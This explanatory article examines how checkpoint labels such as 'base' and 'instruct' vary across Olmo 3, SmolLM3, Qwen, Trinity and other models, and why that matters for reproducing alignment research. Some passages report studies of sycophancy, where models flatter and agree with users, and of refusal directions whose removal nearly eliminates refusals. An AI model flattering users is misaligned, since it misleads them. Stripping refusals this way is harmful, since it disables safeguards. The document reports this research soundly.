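# Ambiguous Checkpoint Names and Reproducibility in AI Alignment Research

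## Training stages, checkpoints and the names they carry

A large language model is a neural network that assigns probabilities to the next piece of a text. Its behavior depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A checkpoint is a copy of those weights saved at one point in training. Developers save many checkpoints but usually publish only a few, under short labels such as "base", "instruct" or "chat".

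No standard defines checkpoint names such as "base". One developer's "base" model has trained only on web pages, papers and code, while another's has also trained on billions of tokens of worked problems and sample conversations. This ambiguity matters in alignment research, the study of how to make AI systems behave as their developers and users intend, because much of that research compares two checkpoints and attributes their differences to the training done between them. A reader who has different checkpoints in mind from the author will attribute those differences to different training.

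### The stages of a pipeline

*Midtraining Bridges Pretraining and Posttraining Distributions* (Liu, Neubig and Xiong, 2026) describes training as a sequence of phases. Each phase has a dataset and an objective, and starts from the weights the earlier phases produced. Identifying a checkpoint means giving its place in that sequence.

Olmo 3, a family of models from the Allen Institute for AI (Ai2), is a good example because Ai2 published the data, the code and the intermediate checkpoints. Ai2 promised "reproducible research at scale" in its November 2025 launch announcement, *Olmo 3*. The models come in two sizes, with 7 billion and 32 billion weights (7B and 32B). Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues (2025) document each stage of training in a paper also titled *Olmo 3*.

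Pre-training comes first and takes by far the most computing power. The Olmo 3 data amount to 5.9 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). About 76% are web pages, 14% academic PDFs and 7% code. The model learns to predict each token from the tokens before it, which means minimizing

L(θ) = −Σ log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁; θ),

where θ stands for the weights and xₜ for the token at position t. The resulting checkpoint continues text. Given a question, it may simply carry on the wording of the question, as the machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka points out. Ettinger and colleagues kept question-answer pairs and chat transcripts for later stages, partly because such data have an outsized effect on test scores.

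Mid-training keeps the pre-training objective but changes the data. Liu and colleagues write that the term "lacks a standard definition". They use it for an intermediate phase, shorter than pre-training, that mixes specialized material with general text. If the phase uses only specialized material, they call it continued pre-training. Olmo 3's mid-training covers 100 billion tokens. A third of these are filtered web pages and PDFs, a fifth are mathematics and a fifth are code. About 6% are instruction data, including examples from the fine-tuning set of Tülu 3, an earlier Ai2 recipe. Another 8% are "thinking traces", which are reasoning written out step by step.

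In a trial that held the total number of tokens constant, Ettinger and colleagues found that adding those last two ingredients raised the average score on their tests for base models from 48.8 to 50.7, and the mathematics score from 43.1 to 48.7. Models trained with the special markers that separate the turns of a chat went on to produce them unprompted, and one mathematics score fell from 49 to 0, so the researchers removed the markers. A base model may therefore have been trained on chats even if it never produces chat markers.

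The effect of instruction data varies, though. Liu and colleagues pre-trained small models, with up to one billion weights, and varied only the mid-training mix. At the largest size, a mix with 20% code lowered the error on a later coding task from 2.174 to 1.888, while a mix with 5% instruction data changed the error by at most 0.002 on any of four tasks. Because they measured prediction error, their results don't show whether a small amount of instruction data changes how a model treats a user.

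A shorter stage then extends the text Olmo 3 can handle from 8,192 to 65,536 tokens. It uses 50 billion tokens for the 7B model and 100 billion for the 32B, two thirds of them from the mid-training mix. Developers run this stage at different points. According to Ettinger and colleagues, Llama 3.1 models went through it before mid-training, Qwen 2.5 and 3 after mid-training, and GLM 4.5 only after fine-tuning on instructions.

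The remaining stages are post-training, which turns the model into an assistant or a reasoner. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model on prompts paired with desired responses, raising the probability of each response given its prompt. For Olmo 3 Think, the family's reasoning model, Ettinger and colleagues assembled about 2.3 million examples, with reasoning and answers from other models such as QwQ-32B and DeepSeek R1. About 90,000 of the examples come from safety datasets. The resulting checkpoint writes out its reasoning before answering questions.

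Preference optimization trains on judgments of which of two responses is better. Olmo 3 uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one, with both measured against a fixed reference model. For Olmo 3 Think, Ettinger and colleagues built the pairs without human judges, taking the preferred response from a Qwen model with 32 billion weights and the rejected one from a model in the same family with 0.6 billion. They reasoned that a model learns more from the contrast in quality than from either response alone. The objective mattered as much as the data. A development checkpoint averaged 70.3 across ten tests. Further SFT on the preferred responses lowered that average to 64.5, whereas DPO on the pairs raised it to 72.9.

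The last stage, reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), needs no model answers to imitate. The model writes several responses to a prompt, a checker scores each one, and training makes the better ones more likely. In Olmo 3 the quantity that drives the update is

Aᵢ = rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G),

the reward of response i minus the average reward of all G responses to the same prompt. A program compares mathematical answers with the known solution, runs code against test cases and checks whether a response obeys stated constraints. For general chat, another language model assigns a score between 0 and 1, so "verifiable" fits only part of the stage. RLVR differs from reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which the reward comes from a model trained on human judgments. The main gain was in following precise instructions: the 7B Think model went from 75.9 to 88.2 on IFEval,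 a test of that skill.

### The Olmo 3 checkpoints in order

The sequence branches after the base model. Ettinger and colleagues list repository names for the base and finished models at the start of their report, and the table marks the other checkpoints as intermediate.

| Checkpoint | Trained from | Repository |
|---|---|---|
| After pre-training | Untrained weights | Intermediate |
| After mid-training | Pre-training checkpoint | Intermediate |
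| After long-context extension: **"Olmo 3 Base"** | Mid-training checkpoint | Olmo-3-1025-7B; Olmo-3-1125-32B |
| Think SFT | Olmo 3 Base | Intermediate |
| Think DPO | Think SFT | Intermediate |
| Think, after RLVR | Think DPO | Olmo-3-7B-Think; Olmo-3-32B-Think; Olmo-3.1-32B-Think |
| Instruct SFT | Think SFT | Intermediate |
| Instruct DPO | Instruct SFT | Intermediate |
| Instruct, after RLVR | Instruct DPO | Olmo-3-7B-Instruct; Olmo-3.1-32B-Instruct |
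| RL-Zero, RLVR without SFT or DPO | Olmo 3 Base | Olmo-3-7B-RL-Zero-Math, -Code, -IF, -General and -Mix; Olmo-3.1-7B-RL-Zero-Math and -Code |

In Olmo 3, the label "base" refers to the third checkpoint in the chain. By then the 7B model had trained on 150 billion tokens beyond the end of pre-training, and its score on the developers' mathematics suite had risen from 23.5 to 54.4. Someone who took Olmo 3 Base for the product of pre-training alone would credit that entire gain to the pre-training data. The repository name contains only a size and four digits that look like a date, with no mention of "base" or the training stage.

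The 32B base model is an average of checkpoints rather than a checkpoint in the strict sense. Ettinger and colleagues averaged the weights of two mid-training runs, continued training from that average, and then averaged the last three checkpoints of the long-context stage.

Olmo 3's Instruct SFT starts from Think SFT, rather than directly from the base model as the name "Instruct" suggests, because training on reasoning data first raised a trial version's average score from 44.5 to 47.8. An Olmo 3 Instruct model therefore goes through two rounds of SFT, the first on reasoning traces, though its answers no longer include such traces.

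Olmo-3-32B-Think and Olmo-3.1-32B-Think come from the same reinforcement learning run, after 750 and 2,300 steps respectively. "The 32B Think model after RLVR" could refer to either. Between the two, the score on IFBench, a second test of instruction-following, rose from 47.6 to 68.1, and the safety score rose from 68.8 to 83.6. A safety study would therefore need to identify its model more precisely than by training stage.

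### Why researchers compare checkpoints

Researchers most often use intermediate checkpoints to learn what a training stage added. The final weights alone can't show this, which *2 OLMo 2 Furious* (2025), the report on the previous Olmo generation, gives as a reason for releasing more than the final model. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) used the Olmo 3 checkpoints to look for the origin of sycophancy, a model's tendency to flatter users and agree with them. On a test of agreement with the user's stated opinions, the 7B model scored 71.6% at the base checkpoint, 79.6% after SFT, 81.8% after DPO and 93.5% after the final stage. SFT therefore added 8 points, DPO about 2 and the final stage almost 12. Breaking down the 71.6% by stage would require an earlier checkpoint. If that score is for the released base model, it includes any effect of mid-training.

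Other researchers want a version of the model without safety training, for instance to see what it would do if it had never learned to refuse. They usually use the base checkpoint, but Olmo 3 Base may have trained on some refusals, because Ettinger and colleagues reused Tülu 3's safety prompts for SFT and the mid-training mix already samples the Tülu 3 fine-tuning set. Some models have no released base checkpoint, including Qwen 3 32B, one of Olmo 3's main competitors.

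The third use is to re-run someone else's experiment, and here two kinds of reproducibility need separating.

Reproducibility of numbers means getting the same scores from the same weights. It is only approximate, since models usually pick their words partly at random. When Ettinger and colleagues ran 14 models three times each, the standard deviation averaged 1.5 points on GPQA, a set of hard science questions, and 0.2 on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge. Scores also depend on the test setup. For Rnj-1 Instruct, a model from Essential AI, they measured 16.1 on a mathematics competition where its developer had reported 43.3. They attributed the gap to the model's tendency to answer in code, which their setup did not execute for such tasks.

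When scores differ, an unclear label adds another possible cause. It can also lead to scores that match even though the checkpoints differ, which is harder to notice. The 7B Think model scores 45.8 on GPQA after SFT and 46.2 when finished, a difference well within the noise. A researcher who loaded the SFT checkpoint by mistake would match the published GPQA result and conclude that the setup was correct. On IFEval, the same mistake would lower the score by 10 points.

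A conclusion is reproducible if it also holds on another model. Yang and colleagues tested their claim that preference optimization is not the main source of sycophancy on Olmo 3, Tülu 3 and SmolLM3, and found that this stage raised the sycophancy score in four of nine comparisons. Such a test depends on matching training stages across model families. The final checkpoints of Olmo 3 and Tülu 3 follow a round of RLVR that SmolLM3 lacks, so "final" does not refer to the same training in all three families. When a second team fails to find the effect on a new model, the two models may really differ, or the teams may have compared different points in training under the same name. Exact repository names identify the weights each team used, but to match stages the teams also need to know what each checkpoint was trained on.

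Checkpoint names are ambiguous partly because one word can mean several things. Raschka notes that labels such as "base" and "instruct" indicate how a checkpoint was made, how people should use it and what behavior to expect, and these don't always match. The uses of "reference model" vary the most. In preference optimization, it means the model from which training measures divergence. Ettinger and colleagues also use it for Gemma 3 4B, a Google model outside the Olmo 3 lineage that they tested for selecting long documents. The table lists the main things each word can refer to.

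| Word | Checkpoints it may refer to |
|---|---|
| "base" | The end-of-pre-training checkpoint; the checkpoint after mid-training; the released base, after any further stages; the parent model of whatever fine-tuned model is under discussion |
| "instruct", "chat" | The checkpoint after SFT only; after preference optimization; after reinforcement learning |
| "reasoning", "thinking" | A separately trained checkpoint; a mode of a model that can also answer directly |
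| "reference model" | The reference policy in preference optimization or reinforcement learning; the parent model; a baseline for comparison; an unrelated model that scores text |

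## What "base model" refers to

Researchers use "base model" in at least four senses. One checkpoint can fit several of them at once, so researchers often don't notice that they mean different things until someone draws a conclusion that holds in only one sense.

The older sense of "base model" is defined by training data: the model has learned to predict text that people wrote and developers collected, mostly from the web. In *Base LLMs refuse too*, Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) describe such models in the usual way, as "trained to predict the next token on text scraped from the internet".

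Others define base models by their training objective, regardless of the data. Chan, Zhao and Gaizauskas (2025), in *Position*, define them as those "pre-trained only, without any post-training". They allow training on text generated by other models, and they count mid-training as part of pre-training. Their abstract defines the term more narrowly, as "pretrained on unlabeled corpora only", which seems to exclude a model trained on prompts paired with responses.

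"Base model" can also refer to whatever checkpoint a developer publishes as the base. Ettinger and colleagues write that they "develop Olmo 3 Base in three stages," one of which is mid-training.

Finally, "base" can mean the parent of a fine-tuned model, even when that parent is already an assistant. *Spurious Tool Use* (2026), a study of how models learn to call tools for the wrong reasons, names Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct in an appendix headed "Base Model" and says that "RL training starts directly from the instruction-tuned checkpoint". The base_model field on Hugging Face, a site that hosts models, has the same meaning. "Parent model" would be clearer because it doesn't imply anything about how the parent was trained.

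The objective does not cleanly separate base models from SFT models, because SFT also trains a model to predict the next token. Chan and colleagues distinguish SFT by three features: every example pairs an instruction with a response, special markers show who is speaking, and only the response counts toward the loss. Developers now use versions of all three in stages they call mid-training. Olmo 3's mid-training mix contains instruction data, and the reasoning stage of SmolLM3, a small model from Hugging Face, uses a chat format. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* (2026), a mid-training recipe for coding agents, leaves the tools' responses out of the loss.

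### Mid-training before and after the base

Whether a base model includes mid-training depends on the developer. Olmo 3's "base" checkpoint comes after all of its mid-training, while SmolLM3's comes before the part of mid-training that matters most for reasoning.

According to Hugging Face's model announcement, *SmolLM3* (2025), pre-training covered 11.2 trillion tokens in three phases, the last of which already introduced instruction and reasoning datasets. Two stages followed, both of which Hugging Face calls mid-training. The first used 100 billion tokens to extend the context length. The second made four passes over 35 billion tokens of reasoning data, or 140 billion in all. Hugging Face reports the base model's performance on inputs of 64,000 tokens, so the released base apparently includes the long-context stage. It doesn't include the reasoning stage, which the model card, Hugging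 Face's *SmolLM3*, classes as post-training: "Post-training included midtraining on 140B reasoning tokens".

Olmo 3's mid-training reasoning data, about 8 billion tokens of thinking traces, therefore comes before its base checkpoint, while SmolLM3's 140 billion tokens come after. Someone who compared each base model with its finished model would attribute far more of SmolLM3's reasoning ability than Olmo 3's to post-training, partly because of where Hugging Face chose to take SmolLM3's base checkpoint.

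Definitions of mid-training don't resolve this. SmolLM3's reasoning stage uses two reasoning datasets and no general text, so Liu, Neubig and Xiong would call it continued pre-training. Chan and colleagues describe mid-training as a late part of pre-training that uses a smaller, higher-quality set of unlabeled data. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* instead describes it as a separate stage "on top of a converged base model", so the base model exists before mid-training starts.

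Mid-training varies in size as much as in position. Microsoft's MAI-Base-1, the base for a reasoning model released in 2026, was mid-trained on 3.55 trillion tokens, more than 35 times as many as Olmo 3. Microsoft AI's technical report, *MAI-Thinking-1*, states that all of this text came from the pre-training corpus, filtered and reweighted toward code, science and mathematics.

The meaning of "base model" can even change within one document. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) presents Steerling-8B, which was mid-trained on 150 billion tokens. In a comparison of possible mid-training mixes, "base model" means the checkpoint before mid-training. The paper then compares the mid-trained model with "open base models of comparable size", and there it counts as a base model itself.

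### Base models that refuse

An early dispute over the term "base model" concerned whether such models refuse harmful requests. In 2024 many researchers assumed that models learn to do this only during fine-tuning. Kissane and colleagues tested three base models: Qwen 1.5 (0.5 billion weights), Gemma 2 (9 billion) and LLaMA 1 (7 billion). They gave each one 100 harmful instructions from the public test set JailbreakBench and counted a reply as a refusal if it opened with a phrase such as "I cannot" or "I'm sorry". The base models refused 48% of the requests on average, compared with 90% for the chat models built on them. Both groups refused only 3% of harmless requests, so the base models were responding to the harm in the request. Kissane and colleagues later noted that other researchers had already observed refusals in the base versions of Llama 2 and Gemma 1.

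The contrast matters more than the exact rates, because a base model's reply depends heavily on the prompt. Qwen's base model worked with the chat format used for its fine-tuned version. Gemma's base model mostly repeated the instruction or produced nonsense until the researchers changed the format. A commenter on the post reported results from the same test on Pythia 12B, an older open model. Pythia refused 13% of harmful requests when given a bare prompt. When the prompt first described a helpful and polite assistant, it refused all of them, often by claiming not to understand.

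Kissane and colleagues also computed a "refusal direction" for each model, which is the difference between its average internal activations on harmful and harmless instructions. When they added this direction to the base models' activations, the refusal rate rose above 88%. When they removed it from the Qwen and Gemma base models, refusals almost disappeared. Directions taken from the chat models also worked in those base models. Fine-tuning seemed to have strengthened a mechanism that the base models already had.

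LLaMA 1 behaved differently. Kissane and colleagues chose it because its web data predate ChatGPT's release in November 2022, so it can't have copied ChatGPT's refusals. It still refused about half of the harmful requests, in short, blunt replies, whereas its chat version gave long moral explanations. Removing the refusal direction did not stop the base model from refusing, although it worked in the chat version when the direction came from that version. Fine-tuning may therefore have created a new refusal mechanism in this model. LLaMA 1 was also weaker than the other two models, and the researchers acknowledged that this alone might explain the difference.

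The first commenter asked, "Are these really pure base models?", and suspected undisclosed safety training. Others cited the developers' reports, which say that Qwen2's pre-training data include "high-quality multi-task instruction data" and text written by earlier Qwen models, and that Google filtered Gemma 2's data to remove "unwanted or unsafe utterances". The evidence on Qwen is indirect because the experiment used Qwen 1.5, and nobody in the thread could describe that model's training data. Kissane and colleagues nevertheless added a limitation, crediting a comment by the researcher Lawrence Chan. They wrote that filtered or synthetic pre-training data could "blur the lines between the standard definitions" of base and chat models.

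One participant in the thread argued that a model trained on filtered data, with some instruction examples added late, has still learned to predict the next word on the internet. Another participant agreed that the objective was next-token prediction and disputed only the phrase "on the internet", because private instruction examples and synthetic text did not come from there.

How much of the result holds depends on which definition is right. If the training objective defines a base model, all the models qualify and the finding stands as published. If a base model must be trained on collected human text, only LLaMA 1 and Pythia qualify. Both refuse some requests, which is evidence that refusal doesn't require instruction data or ChatGPT transcripts. One participant searched Pythia's training data for refusals of this kind and found none. But the more specific claim, that fine-tuning strengthens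 an existing mechanism, is based on Qwen and Gemma, the two models whose training data are in doubt.

### Qwen2.5 and the R1-Zero replications

The same question arose in 2025 over a much more prominent result. The Chinese company DeepSeek had trained R1-Zero by applying reinforcement learning to DeepSeek-V3-Base without any SFT first. As training went on, R1-Zero's responses grew longer, and it began to stop and reconsider its reasoning. This became known as the "aha moment", and it suggested that reinforcement learning alone could create self-reflection. Teams that tried to reproduce the result mostly started from Qwen2.5 base models, which are far smaller than DeepSeek-V3-Base.

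In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) examined what those base models could do beforehand. They posed 500 mathematics questions without any surrounding format and had OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini judge whether each reply answered the question or merely continued the text. The Qwen2.5 models answered every time. DeepSeek-V3-Base answered least often, so the researchers called it "a nearly pure base model". That label describes the model's behavior and doesn't establish what it was trained on. Olmo 3 Base's training data, for example, included conversations with the chat markers removed.

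They also measured accuracy under different prompts. The figures are averages over five mathematics tests.

| Prompt | Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | Qwen2.5-Math-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Question alone, no template | 33.1 | 38.2 |
| Four worked examples first | 19.7 | 23.8 |
| Qwen's chat template | 24.2 | 26.5 |
| R1 template, with tags for reasoning and answer | 7.9 | 0.0 |

Researchers traditionally get answers from a base model by including worked examples in the prompt, which show it what kind of text to continue. With Qwen2.5-Math, the examples lowered the score. Liu, Chen and colleagues suspected that Qwen's developers had pre-trained the models on questions joined to their answers, which would make a question without examples the most familiar prompt. If they were right, they wrote, these base models are "already SFT-like". Qwen's report mentions that pre-training included question-answer data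 from a chat model.

The choice of prompt for the base model can account for most of an apparent gain. If reinforcement learning brought the 7B model to an average of 45, the improvement would be 45 points over the base model's score with the R1 template, but about 7 points over its score with the bare question.

The "aha moment" also predates the reinforcement learning. Given the R1 template, DeepSeek-V3-Base already wrote "Aha" and "wait" and went back to check its work. R1-Zero did so more often, but Liu, Chen and colleagues found that its self-reflection did not necessarily go with higher accuracy. They also traced part of the growth in response length to the training formula. The usual algorithm, GRPO, divides each response's contribution by its number of tokens, so each token in a wrong answer of 1,000 tokens carries a tenth of the penalty of one in a wrong answer of 100. As a result,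 training discourages long wrong answers less than short ones.

Reinforcement learning may do more than reveal behaviors already present in the base model. In *SimpleRL-Zoo*, Zeng, Huang and colleagues (2025) applied one recipe to ten base models from several families. They used GPT-4o to look for behaviors such as verification and backtracking, because keywords like "wait" had proved unreliable. Qwen2.5 models with 7 and 32 billion weights showed these behaviors from the start and changed little. In Mistral-Small-24B, verification and backtracking rose from nearly 0% to about 50% of responses. In Llama-3.1-8B and DeepSeek-Math-7B, which are also outside the Qwen family, rates of verification and of working through cases started low and rose three- to fourfold.

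During reinforcement learning, the Mistral model's accuracy with one attempt eventually exceeded its base model's accuracy with eight. Zeng and colleagues took results like this as evidence that reinforcement learning does more than reorder answers the base model would have found anyway. The strong claim that reinforcement learning creates self-reflection from nothing failed for DeepSeek-V3-Base and for the Qwen models used in most replications, but the weaker claim that it makes a rare behavior common in some models held up.

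Another problem with Qwen2.5 is that its pre-training data probably included problems from MATH-500, a widely used test. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning or Memorization?*, gave models the first 60% of each MATH-500 problem and asked for the rest. Qwen2.5-Math-7B reproduced the remaining text exactly for 54.6% of the problems, the general-purpose Qwen2.5-7B for 21.2%, and Llama-3.1-8B for 3.8%. On a version of LiveMathBench newer than the models, all three reproduced none. Wu and colleagues also found that much of Qwen2.5-Math-7B's apparent gain from reinforcement learning only restored the score it already had without a template.

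Contamination may explain an odder finding from the same year. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of unreliable reward signals, reports that Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 when training rewarded its answers at random, and 29.1 points when it rewarded correct ones. Llama and OLMo 2 models gained little or got worse. Wu and colleagues repeated the experiment on freshly generated arithmetic problems, which no model could have memorized. On these problems, correct rewards produced steady gains, random rewards made training unstable, and inverted rewards made the model worse. They concluded that random rewards only help Qwen recall memorized answers.

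Later work hasn't settled the matter. *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) also starts from the hypothesis that such training switches the model from reasoning to memory. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) argues that contamination isn't the full explanation, because its training problems came from sources absent from Qwen's published list. This rules out contamination in the training problems, but a contaminated test would still inflate the results. *Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open in October 2026, because the studies differ in prompts, models and training settings. One rival explanation is that the algorithm amplifies Qwen's existing tendency to reason in code. Another, supported by some gains outside the Qwen family, is that random rewards help any sufficiently strong model.

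All three accounts depend on what the model had learned before reinforcement learning began, and Qwen's developers have not published the data that would show it. Ettinger and colleagues built Olmo 3 RL-Zero for this reason, noting that the leading open experiments of this type all started from models with undisclosed pre-training or mid-training data. Earlier training also shaped Olmo 3 Base, but that training data is public, and the team removed reinforcement learning problems that overlapped with it.

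### Developers' usage in 2026

In 2026 some developers began to spell out what their base models contain, and their choices show how far the meanings of "base model" have diverged. Microsoft AI stayed closest to the idea of a model trained on human text. It used no text from language models in pre-training and tried to filter such text out of what it collected. Mid-training added no new source, so the model started reinforcement learning with "no prior exposure to reasoning traces". Yet the pre-training data for MAI-Base-1 hardly mirrors the web, since code makes up 54.6% of its tokens and general web text 14.9%.

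*The Base Model is Dead* (Singh, 2026) argues that the old concept no longer fits. It is an engineering conference talk by Varun Singh, who leads pre-training at Arcee AI, an American developer of open models. Singh compared Microsoft's 15% with the roughly 85% of web text in the training mix of GPT-3, OpenAI's model from 2020. The comparison exaggerates the drop, because Microsoft counts web pages about science and mathematics in separate categories. Even if all of Microsoft's science, mathematics and multilingual tokens came from web pages, the share would be only about 38%.

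Singh's other example, Nvidia's Nemotron 3 Ultra, points the opposite way from Microsoft. Three categories in its pre-training mix are labeled "SFT" and contain the question-and-answer data that developers used to save for post-training. He proposed replacing the usual sequence of stages with two: supervised learning through next-token prediction, and reinforcement learning. That suits an engineer allocating computing power, but it is less useful for tracing where a trait such as refusal came from, because it puts training on web text and fine-tuning on written refusals in the same stage.

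Arcee AI released three separately named checkpoints from different stages of one training run of Trinity Large, a model with about 400 billion weights. *Trinity-Large-Base* is the full base model after 17 trillion tokens, including mid-training and context extension. *Trinity-Large-TrueBase* comes from the 10-trillion-token mark, before the final reduction of the learning rate (the "anneal") and before any instruction data. Trinity-Large-Preview is a lightly post-trained chat model. The announcement, *Trinity Large*, gives this reason for releasing TrueBase: "Most 'base' releases have some instruction data baked in."

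Even TrueBase doesn't meet the older definition. *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (Sirovatka, Jaghouar et al., 2026) describes the training data as a mixture of curated web text and synthetic text. According to Arcee AI, the full dataset of 17 trillion tokens includes more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens. Only 7 trillion tokens came after the TrueBase checkpoint, so if the run used all of the synthetic text, at least a trillion tokens of it went into TrueBase. Most of the synthetic text rephrases existing documents, as Singh explained, so it differs from sample conversations, but a language model still wrote it.

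The table applies the criteria to the checkpoints discussed so far.

| Checkpoint | Only collected human text? | Only next-token prediction? | Mid-training included? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 Base | No | Yes | Yes |
| SmolLM3 base | No | Yes | Apparently only the long-context part |
| MAI-Base-1 | Yes, as far as the filters worked | Yes | Yes |
| Trinity-Large-TrueBase | Almost certainly not | Yes | No |
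| Trinity-Large-Base | No | Yes | Yes |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, as the "base" of an experiment | No | No | Post-training included too |

### Keeping the word and qualifying it

The best argument for keeping "base" comes from Chan and colleagues, who think the training objective changes what a model's mistakes mean. They offer the comparison of a classifier trained to tell benign tumors from malignant ones. If it predicts the sex of older patients badly, nobody should call that a bias, because it never learned to predict sex. A base model likewise learns to produce plausible text, whether or not the text is correct. A good textbook may print a wrong answer to explain the error, and a base model that continues a question with such an answer has done what it learned to do. An instruct model is trained on responses meant to fulfill the request, so a wrong answer from it counts as a failure. Findings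 about reasoning in base models may therefore not carry over to assistants, although Chan and colleagues list several studies that tested only base models and drew conclusions about language models in general.

They think better data doesn't remove the difference, because good educational text also contains deliberate mistakes. They found examples in OLMo 2's pre-training data, including a worked Bayesian inference problem with a mistaken solution.

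Part of the argument assumes that chat markers never appear in pre-training, so that a marker reliably prompts the model to respond helpfully. Qwen 1.5's base model handled its chat format easily, which casts doubt on this assumption for at least one model family. The distinction between base and instruct models still predicts a good deal about behavior, as the gap between 48% and 90% refusals shows, but for some models it has become a difference of degree.

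The argument for qualifying the word "base" is that a small amount of data can substantially change a model's benchmark scores. *Index SLM Technical Report* (2026) describes a controlled test in which the developers continued pre-training one checkpoint along two branches, identical except that one had 7% instruction data in the mix. That branch scored about 7 points higher on MMLU, enough to reorder public leaderboards. The developers could have called either branch "base", but they released two models, named Pure and Boost, so that readers can take the difference into account.

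This seems to conflict with Liu, Neubig and Xiong's finding that 5% instruction data made almost no difference, but they measured prediction error after fine-tuning, when every model had already seen examples of the target task. The Index developers compared the checkpoints before any fine-tuning, when familiarity with a question's format can still raise a score.

Trinity's two base checkpoints can't be compared as cleanly. Trinity-Large-Base was trained on 7 trillion more tokens than TrueBase, with a different data mix, a lower final learning rate and a longer context. Any difference in their behavior could come from any of these.

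A qualified name can still mislead if readers take it for a full description. Arcee called another checkpoint "Base-Pre-Anneal", which identifies its exact stage of training. But the model card, Arcee AI's *Trinity Mini Base Pre Anneal*, says the model had already trained on significant amounts of mathematics and code. The name alone would mislead someone looking for a model without specialized data.

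The term "base model", used without further detail, does the most harm in comparisons across developers. Microsoft AI tested MAI-Base-1 against what it calls contemporaneous base models. The repository it cites for Kimi K2 has a name ending in "Base", but the one for DeepSeek V4 Pro does not, so readers can't tell from the names alone whether both checkpoints precede post-training. *Priming Base Models for Agentic Post-Training* partly avoids this problem by putting every candidate through the same SFT run and comparing the outcomes, because direct measurements on base models did not reliably predict results after post-training. This is a sound way to choose a starting point for an assistant, but it can't show what a base model was like before the SFT.

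Researchers who claim that a trait such as refusal or sycophancy was "already present in the base model" need to name the model and say whether the checkpoint comes before or after mid-training, and whether its training data included instructions, conversations or text from other models. If the developer hasn't disclosed this, they can say only that the trait was present in the released base model.

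## What "instruct" and "chat" refer to

"Instruct" and "chat" describe how people use a model. An instruct model carries out requests, and a chat model holds a conversation. Most current assistants do both, and neither word specifies how a model was trained. Someone who attributes the difference between a base model and its "instruct" version to RLHF may be crediting a training stage that never took place. Many researchers made this mistake in 2022 about OpenAI's text-davinci-002.

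### Recipes behind the names

"Instruct" is associated with RLHF largely because of InstructGPT, OpenAI's instruction-following version of GPT-3. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu et al., 2022) describes its training in three steps. First, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts paired with good responses written by human labelers. Second, labelers ranked model outputs on 33,000 prompts, and the researchers trained a reward model to predict those rankings. Third, the researchers used proximal policy optimization (PPO), a reinforcement learning algorithm, to train the fine-tuned model to write responses that the reward model scored highly. This step used 31,000 prompts and no new human labels.

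OpenAI itself used "instruct" for models trained in different ways. In a footnote, Ouyang and colleagues mention "earlier versions of the InstructGPT models" that the company trained only on demonstrations, but they don't give the API names of these versions. The footnote most likely refers to davinci-instruct-beta, since that was the first instruction-following GPT-3 model OpenAI launched. If so, the first OpenAI model with "instruct" in its name was trained without RLHF.

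Meta's Llama 2-Chat comes closer to the three-step recipe. According to *Llama 2* (2023), Meta started with SFT on prompts and answers written by annotators. It then checked 180 examples by hand and found that the fine-tuned model's answers were often as good as the annotators'. Meta moved more of the annotation budget to preference judgments and repeated reward modeling and RLHF several times.

Google labels its Gemma assistants "IT", for "instruction-tuned". *Gemma* (2024) describes SFT followed by RLHF, with a reward function trained on pairs of responses that human raters had compared. The function follows the Bradley-Terry model, in which

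P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + exp(r(B) − r(A))),

where r is the reward of a response. Equal rewards give a probability of one half, and a reward advantage of 2 gives about 88%. The Gemma team also had people compare the 7B assistant with Mistral's 7B Instruct model, and Gemma won 61.2% of the time. A comparison like this is a fair way to rank finished assistants, which is what the labels are good for, but it doesn't isolate the effect of RLHF in either of them.

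Alibaba used a different method for its Qwen2 assistants but gave it the same name. *Qwen2 Technical Report* (2024) describes SFT on more than 500,000 examples, followed by a stage titled "Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback". Both parts of that stage use DPO. The offline part trains on an existing set of preference pairs. In the online part, the model writes several responses to a prompt, a reward model picks the best and the worst, and DPO trains on that pair. The reward model's score is never used as the reward in a reinforcement learning update.

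By 2026 "RLHF" could also refer to training without any newly collected human feedback. *Rufus-Air* (September 2026), an open post-training recipe, ends with reinforcement learning against a publicly available reward model and a length penalty. The prompts come from HH-RLHF, a public dataset of human preferences, but the developers used the dataset's human judgments only for an offline analysis, not in this stage of training.

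| Model | Training after SFT | Reinforcement learning against a reward model? |
|---|---|---|
| davinci-instruct-beta | Probably none | No |
| Llama 2-Chat | Repeated reward modeling and RLHF | Yes |
| Gemma IT | RLHF | Yes |
| Qwen2 Instruct | DPO on existing pairs, then on pairs a reward model selects | No |
| Olmo 3 Instruct | DPO, then RLVR | Mostly not; another language model scores general chat |
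| Rufus-Air | Ends with reinforcement learning on an open reward model | Yes |

A model's date gives some indication of its recipe. Lambert and Timbers (2026), in *Frontier Post-Training Recipe Survey*, associate 2022 and 2023 with the InstructGPT sequence. For 2024, they describe a pattern of SFT, DPO and RLVR in open recipes, citing Llama 3 and Tülu 3, while closed developers used many stages of RLHF. This is a pattern across models, so it doesn't establish that Llama 3 Instruct went through all three stages. Large-scale reinforcement learning for reasoning became central in 2025. They write that in 2026 recipes have fragmented into many specialist models, and that developers increasingly use several of these as teachers for one final model. An assistant trained that way can pick up traits from models outside its own chain of checkpoints, and its developer may still call it "instruct".

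### Qwen's reversed suffix

A developer can also change what a suffix, or its absence, means from one model generation to the next. In the Qwen2.5 family, Qwen2.5-14B is the base model and Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct is the assistant. In the Qwen3 family, released in 2025, Qwen3-14B is the post-trained model and Qwen3-14B-Base is the base model.

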